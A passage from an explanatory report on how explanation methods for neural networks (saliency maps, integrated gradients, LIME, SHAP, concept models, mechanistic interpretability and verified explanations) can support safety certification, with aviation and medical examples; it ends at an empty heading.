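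The experts were more sceptical about certification. Some thought that explanation methods would have little influence, because performance thresholds would be enough or because the methods could never be robust enough for complex applications. Others argued that anything that finds defects belongs in certification, but only as a small piece of evidence beside testing and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a certain property). Almost all agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies. The researchers summarised the expected impact on certification as medium in eight of the 15 interviews, lower in six and higher in one, which was with an expert in explanation methods who had comparatively little certification experience.

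Two interviewees raised a more serious problem for assessors, which is that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard but have no process for checking whether it is correct. A manufacturer that uses explanation methods can submit wrong evidence without being dishonest, for example because two methods give different explanations of the same output. Fresz and colleagues see two possible solutions. Manufacturers could guarantee that their explanations are correct, which they can hardly do with current methods, or certifiers could examine how manufacturers produced them, which requires expertise that many certifiers may not have. Until one of these happens, an assessor who accepts a heat map as evidence has to trust that it is faithful to the model.

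Fresz and colleagues found the interviewees through their own professional networks, and all of them came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. To protect the interviewees' anonymity, the researchers published little about their backgrounds, so readers can't tell how many had assessed a real product. Fresz and colleagues argue that more interviews would have changed little because opinions had converged, but people from the same networks might well agree with each other more than assessors elsewhere would.

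An earlier study had a larger and more varied sample. For *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, Decker, Gross and colleagues (2023) interviewed 36 people from Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes. Most worked in development or management, and only two were certification engineers and at most three were safety engineers, so the study is better evidence of what industry expects from assessors than of what assessors want.

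These interviewees disagreed about whether certifiers need to understand a model. Some wanted certifiers to test it as a black box, on data hidden from developers, and argued that only its performance should matter. Others expected certifiers to demand that developers understand their models in depth. Hidden data would stop developers from tuning a network to the test, but testing alone could not show that failures are rare enough for many critical uses. Certifiers would need other grounds for confidence, and the developers' understanding of the model is an obvious candidate.

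The two studies largely agree on safety. Decker and colleagues' interviewees thought explanation methods were useful for finding errors and supporting audits, but could not establish a safety claim by themselves. One reason is that safety arguments usually depend on causes, whereas networks learn correlations. Another is that safety engineers often did not know the methods existed. Decker and colleagues also found that data scientists disliked taking responsibility for their models, and several interviewees hoped explanation methods would relieve them of some of it. This use is doubtful because the developers would still have to justify the risk.

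Delseny and colleagues, engineers who want to get such systems certified, also distinguish explanations by audience. Users need something easy to interpret with little detail, while developers need a precise account of how outputs depend on inputs. Regulators check safety and transparency, and may also require evidence that users get the explanations they need. The white paper defines understanding a system as being able to work out how it will behave without running experiments on it. Under this demanding definition, an assessor who has studied an explanation of a pedestrian detector should be able to predict which new images the detector will get wrong.

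Certification companies have also begun to publish guidance. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) cover the roles of those who provide and deploy a system, its operational context and the quality of its data, and include a separate section on assessment. These topics match assessors' questions about purpose and data, which developers answer mainly from records.

### Europe's aviation objectives

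EASA sets numbered objectives for explanations in Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024 as non-binding guidance. Three of them, EXP-01 to EXP-03, concern explanations for people other than the end users.

Under EXP-01, the applicant (the company seeking approval) should list everyone other than end users who needs explanations at any stage of the system's life, along with their roles, responsibilities, expected expertise and any assumptions about their training. EASA expects the list to include at least engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. Under EXP-02, the applicant should describe what each group needs to support development and learning assurance, which is EASA's term for the controlled, documented and verified handling of data, training and the resulting model. Under EXP-03, the applicant should identify and document methods that meet those needs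 for the whole model, single outputs or both.

According to EASA, explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, detect bias that remains after training, and support the claim that the component has no unintended behaviour. The first goal concerns what the component relies on, and the second concerns one way it can fail. The third is much harder to reach. An explanation method can reveal an unintended behaviour, such as a dependence on shadows, but if it reveals none, the network may still have one that the method missed or that none of the examples triggered.

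EASA calls learning assurance a prerequisite for explainability, which it considers impractical without the confidence that learning assurance provides. It also accepts that learning assurance may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough, so the two have to compensate for some of each other's limitations.

The objectives apply again when developers change a model, but not always in full. EASA's table lists four kinds of change. Three require the applicant to revisit the choice of explanation methods, but only one requires revisiting the list of people and their needs. This is sensible because a retrained network may behave differently while the assessor's needs stay the same.

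EASA leaves the choice of methods open. For networks that process images, it mentions pictures of the patterns that parts of the network respond to, simple approximations of the model around a single output, and saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most affected an output. It gives these only as examples because it expects better methods to emerge. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives on trustworthiness analysis and assurance, so developers have to work out their own.

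The wording may still change. EASA published a draft of Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. EASA says the draft also covers symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge), reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), and operations with no human present. According to an unsigned blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft still separates explanations for the people who use a system from more technical ones for engineers, certifiers and investigators.

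If SMIRK were an aircraft function, its developers might list the assessor under EXP-01, record under EXP-02 that the assessor needs to know whether the network depends on shadows, and choose saliency maps under EXP-03. But the maps might be unfaithful, and none of the three objectives explicitly requires the developers to check. The assessor should therefore also ask for the test without shadows.

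## Explaining a model from its inputs, outputs and training data

An assessor who receives a heat map or a ranking of inputs needs to know what calculation produced it. The most widely used methods do not change the trained network. They measure how its output responds to changes in the input, or search for the training examples that shaped that output. Most explain one output at a time.

### Saliency maps and integrated gradients

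The simplest saliency map shows how sensitive one output of a trained network, such as the score for "pedestrian", is to each pixel in an image. It uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter, and displays the pixels that affect the score most in the brightest colours. The map partly shows what the network relies on in that image.

A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it can be zero even when the output depends on the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input, where the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input appears irrelevant, although reducing it to 0 would also reduce the output to 0. Similarly, if a detector's score has already levelled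 off for a very clear image of a pedestrian, the pixels showing the pedestrian could appear irrelevant.

Their own method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that represents missing information, often a black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradients along the way. For a network with output F, the contribution of pixel i is:

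IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the single-input example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. The contributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

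The choice of baseline can change the result. The formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so a pixel that matches the baseline always gets zero. With a black baseline, the black pixels of a pedestrian's coat would get zero even if the network recognised the person by that dark shape. An assessor should ask which baseline the developers used and whether another one gives a similar map.

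Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients by listing properties that any good attribution method should have, because they could not tell from experiments whether the network or the explanation method was at fault. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the claim that only integrated gradients has the original properties. The paper proves the claim for four other sets of properties. These proofs are mathematical, so experiments are still needed to show whether the attribution maps help people find faults.

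In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin objects that a saliency map shows which part of an image matters but not how the network uses it. In her example, the maps of a dog photograph for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see the problem. An assessor can also ask for the maps for wrong labels.

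### Local surrogate models

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME works with any model the user can run, so an assessor could apply it to a supplier's component without seeing inside. For an image, LIME first divides the picture into patches of similar pixels. It makes many variants by greying out random patches and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model, called a surrogate, that estimates the original model's score based on which patches are visible. Variants closer to the original picture count more in the fit. The result is a short list of patches, each with a weight for or against the output. If a shadow had a large positive weight for a detection, the assessor would have a reason to test the detector without shadows.

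Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME attributed the program's predictions partly to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test messages had the same pattern, so the accuracy figure did not reveal it.

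LIME explains an output only in terms of the pieces of the input it removes. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No set of patches can explain that label, because the tone covers the whole picture. If haze affected a pedestrian detector's output, LIME could miss it for the same reason. The surrogate may also fit badly if the model's behaviour is complicated even for images close to the original, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well it fits.

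The method also depends on chance. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that LIME explanations contain several sources of uncertainty that users should not ignore. An assessor can ask the developers to repeat the calculation with new random variants and check whether the same patches still rank highest. The score may also fall because an image with grey holes looks unlike anything in the training data, whatever the missing patch contained, and repeating the calculation does not correct for this.

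### Shapley values and a braking score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the model's inputs and the winnings are its output. Suppose v(S) is the output when only the inputs in set S are available, s is the number of inputs in S, and n is the total number. The Shapley value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ (s! (n − s − 1)! / n!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

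The sum covers every set S that leaves out input i. It is equivalent to adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the output changes when input i is added.

Suppose a car calculates a braking score from a camera and a radar. The score is 0.1 with neither sensor, 0.5 with only the camera, 0.3 with only the radar and 0.9 with both. Adding the camera first raises the score from 0.1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.4. Adding it after the radar raises the score from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6. The camera's Shapley value is the average of these gains, 0.5. The radar raises the score by 0.2 when added first and 0.4 when added second, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.8, the full gain from using both sensors.

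These two numbers hide how the sensors work together. Separately, the camera adds 0.4 and the radar 0.2, which makes 0.6. The other 0.2 appears only when both are available, and the Shapley calculation gives half of it to each. A car whose sensors do not interact at all can have the same Shapley values:

| Sensors available | Score in car A | Score in car B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
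| Camera only | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Radar only | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In car B, the camera always adds 0.5 and the radar always adds 0.3. Suppose both cars brake when the score is above 0.55. Car A needs both sensors to brake, while car B needs only the camera, so a radar failure would stop only car A from braking. An engineer drawing a fault tree could not learn this from the Shapley values. The assessor should ask for the scores themselves when there are few enough inputs to list them.

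The number of combinations doubles with each extra input, so 20 inputs have more than a million. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, developed SHAP to estimate Shapley values from fewer runs. One version fits a linear model to random combinations, much as LIME does, but weights them so that the result approximates the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values because they are the only way to divide an output into a sum of contributions that has three properties they consider desirable. The contributions add up to the output, missing inputs contribute zero, and an input's value never falls when the model changes so that the input matters more.

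Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP has to simulate its absence by averaging over values the input might have had. To simplify the calculation, users often assume that the inputs are independent. In a car they are not, because a camera and a radar usually detect the same pedestrian. A calculation that assumes independence may combine an image of a pedestrian with radar readings from an empty road, so the explanation depends partly on how the model handles situations that rarely occur.

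Shapley values and integrated gradients can also disagree when both are calculated correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs. From a baseline of 0, the first input rises to 1 and the second to 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, which determined the output, while Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. An assessor who gets different rankings from the two methods therefore cannot assume that one of them contains an error.

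Engineers still use these methods widely. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) describe uses of SHAP and related methods in fluid mechanics, combustion and renewable energy. They also warn that an explanation can create a false sense of understanding, and that users need to check whether it is faithful and stable.

### Counterfactuals and influential examples

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to change for the model to produce a specified different output. A search program looks for the smallest such change. If a model classifies a patient as too ill to leave hospital, the explanation might list the measurements that would have to improve. Counterfactuals are useful for answering an assessor's questions about failure because they show how close a case was to a different result.

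Which change is smallest depends on how the developers measure it. Rudin points out that the answer can differ from person to person, since one loan applicant may find it easier to reduce a debt and another to increase an income. In an image, the smallest change that makes a detector miss a pedestrian may be a faint pattern of noise that no human would notice. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, call such a change an adversarial example and distinguish it from a counterfactual, which a person should be able to interpret. An adversarial example shows that the detector is fragile, but it would not help an investigator understand why the detector missed a particular child.

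Developers can look for influential training examples, which had a large effect on the model or on one of its outputs. The most direct method is to delete an example, train the network again and compare the results. Doing this for every example in a large data set would take far too long, so developers usually estimate the effects without retraining and rank the examples by them. If a detector mistook a poster for a pedestrian, the ranked list might include a training image in which someone had labelled a poster as a person.

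An influential example is not always typical, so Jia and colleagues treat prototypical examples, which represent a larger group of the data, as a separate kind of explanation. Neither kind can show data that the developers never collected, such as images of children.

### Two networks for ventilator patients

McDermid and colleagues' comparison of two ventilator networks shows what a ranking of inputs can tell an assessor. Both networks learned from 1,839 patient admissions to predict whether a patient would be ready to breathe without the machine within the next hour. The team used another 229 admissions to adjust the networks' design and 231 to test them. The convolutional network, a type common in image analysis, was 86.5% accurate, and the plain deep network was 87.1% accurate. Both scored 0.93 or 0.94 on a measure of how well a model separates patients who are ready from those who are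 not, where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

The team ranked the inputs with DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a chosen reference input and traces the differences back to the inputs. This took a minute or two on a modest computer. Both networks relied heavily on a measure of how alert the patient was. Among the other inputs, the convolutional network gave more weight to clinical factors, including ventilator settings, while the deep network gave more weight to age and gender.

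An assessor could conclude that the convolutional network's ranking fits clinical knowledge better, and could ask the deep network's developers why age and gender matter so much. There may be a good answer, at least for age, which can affect how patients recover.

The ranking does not mean that the convolutional network is fairer, because hiding characteristics such as gender from a model rarely removes the risk of bias and can even increase it, as McDermid and colleagues note. Other inputs may be correlated with gender, so a network can treat men and women differently without using gender directly. The rankings also do not show what makes a patient ready to breathe unaided, because they describe only the networks.

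Some of the difference might come from DeepLIFT itself. Sundararajan and colleagues show that it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. McDermid and colleagues cite evidence that its results are usually close to those of integrated gradients, so this may not matter much here, but the assessor can check directly by asking the developers to change only the recorded gender in each test case and count how many predictions change. Jia and colleagues, who studied the same clinical task, conclude that explanation methods have a valuable role in safety assurance but are not sufficient on their own.

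### The case for interpretable models only

Rudin thinks developers should use models that people can understand directly, rather than explain opaque ones afterwards. She argues that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, it would equal the original model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the remaining cases, and the user may not know which those are.

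Even an explanation that predicts the model's outputs well can give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated its scores with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so ProPublica's model could have matched the scores even if COMPAS did not use race.

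She also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences did about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Understanding the results helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

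She argues that such models often exist because a limited amount of data usually fits many different models almost equally well. If there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. The two ventilator networks illustrate the first point, since they reached almost the same accuracy in different ways, but they do not show that a simple model could have matched them.

Rudin suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. One would ban an opaque model whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require developers of opaque models to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Jia and colleagues also prefer the interpretable model when performance is similar, which is close to the first rule. The main disagreement is therefore about how often performance is similar, especially in perception.

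McDermid and colleagues use automated vehicles as their example. They doubt that drivers could use explanations while the car is moving, so they think a more powerful opaque model may be justified if investigators can still analyse it after an incident. Perception is difficult for interpretable models because a short rule about a few pixels would mean nothing to a person. Rudin accepts this, but points to networks that compare parts of an image with parts of training images. Such a network might identify a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. The comparisons determine the output rather than being added afterwards to explain it, and Rudin reports that these networks are roughly as accurate as the original opaque ones.

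### What interpretability costs

Recent evidence mostly supports Rudin on tabular data, meaning named quantities such as age and heart rate. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, evaluated newer additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each input so that people can inspect every one. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, consider that study strong evidence against a general trade-off. In their own benchmark, they compared 16 interpretable methods only with one another, on 216 data sets, and found a different drawback: methods that search for very small models take much longer to train.

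Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared the accuracy of an interpretable system with that of a strong opaque model. Their system makes each prediction with a linear formula, which shows exactly how much each input adds to the score. Across 386 evaluations, it was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the opaque model. It beat CatBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, in 266 of those evaluations. However, the opaque model still helps build each formula by selecting the training cases used to fit it, and the formula does not explain that selection.

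The loss of accuracy can be larger for images. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) studied models that first score an image for named concepts, such as "long beak", and then classify it from those scores alone. On a set of 100 kinds of object, their model was 85.47% accurate, compared with 91.30% for an opaque classifier using the same image encoder, the network that turns pixels into features. On a set of photographs of places, the figures were 35.44% and 47.33%. With a much stronger encoder, the gap on the objects almost disappeared, at 96.14% and 96.56%. A detector that only just met SMIRK's 93% requirement would fall below it with even the smaller loss.

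High accuracy also does not prove that such a model uses its concepts. Tapli and colleagues found that some popular designs were more than 85% accurate on the objects even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters. These designs calculate the concept scores and the final answer in two linear steps, which are equivalent to a single linear step, so the concepts make no difference. They fixed this by adding a non-linear step, after which irrelevant concepts reduced accuracy by about 25 percentage points. They want further checks on whether their improved models pass hidden information through the concept scores.

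Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that concept scores in models that identify bird species contain hidden information beyond the concepts themselves. Classifiers that received only people's descriptions of each photograph, such as the colour of the wings, were about 37% accurate, while common concept models exceed 70%. The descriptions contain errors, so 37% is only a rough guide to the accuracy the concepts can support. When the researchers restricted a model so that each concept score could depend only on a small patch of the image, the accuracy they could recover from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the model often used the bird's head to score concepts about its wings or tail.

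In another test, researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept described. In one widely used type of model, the concept score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. Someone reading the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change in prediction.

For a task like ventilator weaning, an assessor can reasonably adopt Rudin's weaker rule and ask how accurate the best interpretable model was. If the difference is about one percentage point, the developers should have to justify using the opaque model. The case for an opaque pedestrian detector is stronger, although none of these image studies tested pedestrian detection. The model with the smallest accuracy gap still relied on an opaque encoder. If developers offer a detector that reports concepts such as "legs" and "head", the assessor should ask them to blur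 the legs in an image and check whether the score for legs falls.

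## Explaining a model from its internal workings and by proof

Developers of a concept model choose its named features before training. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers train a network in the ordinary way and then search its internal numbers for features that people can recognise. Other researchers use mathematical proof to find a set of inputs that, if held fixed, guarantees an output. Both groups want stronger evidence than a heat map or a ranking of inputs can give.

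### Features inside a landing system

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that locates a runway in a camera image. The network estimates the positions of four points, such as the runway's corners, which a landing system can combine with the runway's known dimensions to calculate the aircraft's position. The runway may be several kilometres away and less than ten pixels wide in the image, so an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres.

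The network divides each image into 256 square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of 384 numbers. A small final step, the head, uses the vectors to score every patch for each of the four points. It then averages the positions of the patches, giving more weight to those with high scores. The head has only about 1,500 adjustable numbers. Valentin and colleagues kept it small so that the earlier parts of the network have to find the runway and encode its location in the vectors.

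It would be convenient if one of the 384 numbers stood for tarmac and another for blue sky, but large networks of this type do not work that way. They seem to represent a feature as a direction, meaning a particular combination of all the numbers. Dictionary learning is a way to find these directions. It approximates each vector z as a sum of features:

z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂

Each d is a feature and each x is its strength in that patch. At most eight of the 512 strengths can be nonzero. The algorithm holds the features fixed while it picks the best few for each vector, then adjusts the features to reduce the remaining error, and repeats. The resulting features accounted for more than 90% of the variation in vectors not used for fitting.

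The head's score for a patch splits up in the same way, because the head multiplies and adds. Suppose a patch contains 3 units of "runway edge" and 1 unit of "haze", and the head gives 0.5 points per unit of edge and 0.1 per unit of haze. The patch scores 1.6, of which 1.5 comes from the edge.

### Sorting content from style

Valentin and colleagues then needed to know which features concern the runway. Their images came from a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite map services. A feature that responds to runway edges should be active about equally often in all four sources, while one that responds to the simulator's textures should be active mainly there. For each feature, they calculated how often it was active in each source and divided the standard deviation of these rates by their mean. They called the more stable half of the features "content" and the other half "style".

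To check the result, they looked at the patches that most strongly activated selected features. The content features responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, and the style features to rendering artefacts and background textures.

Valentin and colleagues estimated how much the head relies on each feature by multiplying the feature's average strength by its weight in the head. Content features accounted for 82% of the total. In a second version of the network, trained without an existing image model, they accounted for 80%, but that version was much less accurate, with a median error of 3.2 pixels compared with 1.9 for the first. They conclude that the measure cannot explain the difference in performance.

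The 82% may also be inflated, because the calculation favours features that are active often, and a feature found in all four sources may be active more often than one found in a single source. The calculation also counts features that are equally strong in every patch, although these cannot move the estimated corners because the head only compares patches with one another. Removing the style features and measuring how far the corners move would be a more direct test, but Valentin and colleagues leave tests of this kind to future work.

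They also point out that the sorting depends on the four sources differing enough. If all four show clear skies, a feature that responds to clear skies counts as content, and the network could depend on good weather without anyone noticing.

Valentin and colleagues propose minimum conditions that a trustworthy network should meet. They do not attempt a full explanation, which they consider out of reach for now because modern networks are too large, nonlinear and entangled. An assessor would have good reason to object to a network that relied mostly on style, but one that relied on content could still be unsafe.

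### A detector built on 34 features

The same features can serve as a check during operation. Valentin and colleagues call an image "out of model scope" if the network's internal vectors lack the content features that the head relies on. The system should discard the four corners the network predicts for such an image, even if the image looks normal and the corners are plausible.

Their detector combines the vectors of the patches that the head weights most into one vector for the whole image, then lists which of the 512 features are present. It treats an image as out of scope unless enough of the right features are present. Each feature can only raise the estimated probability that the image is in scope. The training method penalises the detector for using many features, and at the setting they highlight, it kept 34. Of these, 78% were content features, compared with the 50% expected from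 a random choice.

The detector had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.96, which means there is a 96% chance that it scores a randomly chosen in-scope image higher than a randomly chosen out-of-scope one. AUROC does not measure how many false alarms pilots would get, because that depends on where the developers set the threshold.

Valentin and colleagues made artificial test data by cropping the same pictures in two ways. The in-scope images have the runway inside the frame, and the out-of-scope images have all four of its corners outside. The score therefore shows that the detector can detect whether a runway is there. This could be useful because the design relies on an earlier program to find the runway and crop the picture, and that program might crop the wrong area. But the test does not show whether the detector would detect a runway half hidden by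 fog, or a motorway that looks like a runway. The 512 features also came from the same set of test images, so an assessor should ask for results on new ones.

### Explanations that come with a proof

A formal explanation is a set of inputs that guarantees the output. As long as these inputs keep their values, no change to the others, up to a stated size, can alter the result. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, define it for a network f and an input x. A set A is an explanation if every altered input x′ that satisfies the first two conditions also satisfies the third:

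- x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every input i in A
- |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every other input i
- |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ

Here ε is the largest change allowed to any one input and δ is the largest acceptable change in the output. For a network that assigns labels, the label must stay the same. The set of all inputs is always an explanation, because the output can't change when every input is held fixed, so researchers look for a smaller set. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls an explanation minimal if it stops being one when any single input is removed.

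Testing cannot establish such a guarantee because there are too many possible altered images to check. VeriX, a system built by Wu and colleagues, uses a verifier, a program that calculates with whole ranges of values. The verifier either proves that no allowed change alters the output or finds one that does.

Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian when its score is above 0.5, and gives a certain image 0.95. Allowed changes to the head can lower the score by up to 0.3, changes to the legs by up to 0.2 and changes to the shadow by up to 0.2, and these effects add up. VeriX would test the inputs one at a time, keeping each one free to vary if the guarantee still holds:

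| Input tested | Free to vary during the test | Lowest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Shadow | 0.75 | Can vary |
| Legs | Shadow and legs | 0.55 | Can vary |
| Head | Shadow, legs and head | 0.25 | Must stay fixed |

The explanation is the head alone. If VeriX tested the same inputs in the opposite order, it would free the head first, which leaves a score of at least 0.65. Freeing the legs as well could lower the score to 0.45, so the legs must stay fixed, and the same is true of the shadow. The explanation would then be the legs and the shadow. Both explanations are correct and minimal, but an assessor who received only the first might wrongly conclude that the detector ignores shadows.

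This also happens with real networks. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, an improved system that chooses a better order. For one picture of a 30 mph sign, the original explanation had 276 pixels, many scattered over the background, while the new one had 117, mostly around the number. The network and the picture were the same, so the tidier explanation is not evidence of a better network. Finding the smallest possible explanation would remove some of this arbitrariness, but it takes too long for realistic images.

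VeriX adds an input to the explanation only when the verifier finds a changed image that alters the output, so each input in the explanation comes with a counterfactual. Developers can look at these images to see what kind of change causes an error.

### Aircraft taxiing images

Wu, Wu and Barrett tried VeriX on a network that helps an aircraft stay on a taxiway. A camera on the right wing takes a picture, which software crops and reduces to 27 by 54 grey pixels. From this image, the network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline. It has only two hidden layers, with 20 and 10 neurons, and its average error was 0.82 metres.

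The explanations mostly contained pixels on the centreline and on a more distant line, as one would hope. Some also contained a patch of plain tarmac at the bottom of the picture. Wu, Wu and Barrett think this patch matters because the network has to detect where the centreline is absent as well as where it is present. A heat map that highlighted only the painted lines might have looked more convincing, but it would have omitted the patch.

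They allowed each pixel outside the explanation to change by up to 5%, and suggest that taxiing would therefore be safe under modest changes, such as changes in brightness due to weather. The proof does not support this, because a change in the weather affects the whole picture, including the pixels that the explanation holds fixed. To cover such changes, the developers would have to prove that the estimate stays acceptable when every pixel changes.

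The explanation also depends on ε. In an example with a handwritten zero, allowing changes of only 1% made every pixel irrelevant, so the explanation was empty. A larger ε gives a stronger guarantee but requires more pixels to stay fixed. To judge a formal explanation, an assessor needs to know ε and δ and why they were chosen.

Wu, Wu and Barrett also compared VeriX with Anchors, a faster method that looks for parts of an image that are almost always enough to keep the label. When they placed Anchors explanations on 1,000 other backgrounds, only 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations kept the label every time. They list VeriX as 100% robust, but only against changes of up to 0.5% per pixel. A new background changes the image much more than that, so the comparison doesn't show that VeriX explanations would keep the label in the same test.

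### Run times and network sizes

VeriX took about two minutes per taxiing image on a very small network and almost two and a half hours on a small convolutional one. Later systems are much faster. VeriX+ tests groups of pixels together, which reduced the average time for one traffic-sign network from 32 minutes to about four.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), from Airbus and two research institutions, uses approximate bounds on how far the output could move. These bounds are never too small, so the guarantee still holds, but the explanation may include unnecessary pixels. FAME can free many pixels in one step by adding up their worst possible effects. It cannot test each pixel separately and free all those that pass, because two pixels that are harmless individually may change the output together, like the head and legs in the pedestrian example. On the traffic-sign network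 from the VeriX+ study, FAME took 7.4 seconds per image, compared with 185 seconds for VeriX+ on the same computer, and produced slightly smaller explanations.

FAME also produced the first formal explanations for a small residual network, a type of image network with connections that skip layers. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network. FAME's main search took about 32 minutes per image. Depending on the version, FAME freed an average of about 240 to 480 of the 1,024 pixels, so a typical explanation still contained more than half of the image, even though each free pixel was allowed to change by less than 1%.

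*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) tests its system, FaVeX, on the largest network so far, which has 17.2 million parameters and about 230,000 activations, the points where its calculation can bend. On networks of this size, the verifier often runs out of time before it can decide whether a pixel matters. Earlier systems included these undecided pixels in the explanation, where nobody could distinguish them from pixels that matter. FaVeX puts them in a separate group. Averaged over only three images of handwritten digits, it proved about 327 of 784 pixels irrelevant, found counterfactuals for 207 and could not decide on 249.

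| System | Network | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| VeriX | Taxiing, two layers of 10 neurons | 1 min 55 s |
| VeriX | Taxiing, two layers of 30 neurons | 6 min 27 s |
| VeriX | Taxiing, small convolutional | 2 h 27 min |
| VeriX with approximate bounds | Traffic signs, 106,000 activations | 2 h 26 min |
| VeriX+ | Traffic signs, small convolutional | 4 min 11 s |
| FaVeX | Handwritten digits, 230,000 activations | 1 h 14 min |
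| FaVeX | Everyday objects, 230,000 activations | 1 h 49 min |
| FAME | Everyday objects, small residual network | 32 min |

The researchers used different computers and allowed different changes, so the times indicate only the general scale. An hour per image may be acceptable for an accident investigator with one picture to explain, but not for an assessor who wants to check thousands. It is also too slow for calculating explanations while a car is moving. De Palma and colleagues note that their networks are small compared with many in real use, even though developers had trained the largest ones specifically to make proofs easier. Their system also works only with a simple type of activation function.

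Faster computers will not easily make exact proof practical for large networks. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the computation required grows exponentially with network size. They cite a comparison of verification methods for aircraft collision avoidance in which no tool was both complete and able to handle large networks.

Christensen and colleagues' own solution for collision avoidance doesn't need such proofs. Engineers already have a very large table with the correct advice for each situation, and they use a network to compress it. Christensen and colleagues run the network on every entry and store the correct advice for the ones it gets wrong in a small extra table, which the system consults first. The network gets at least 97% of the entries right. For horizontal manoeuvres, the combined system is almost a thousand times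 smaller than the original table. It is guaranteed to give the correct advice at every point in the table, but not between points. No such table could exist for camera images, because nobody can list every possible picture of a pedestrian with the correct answer.

### What an assessor can claim

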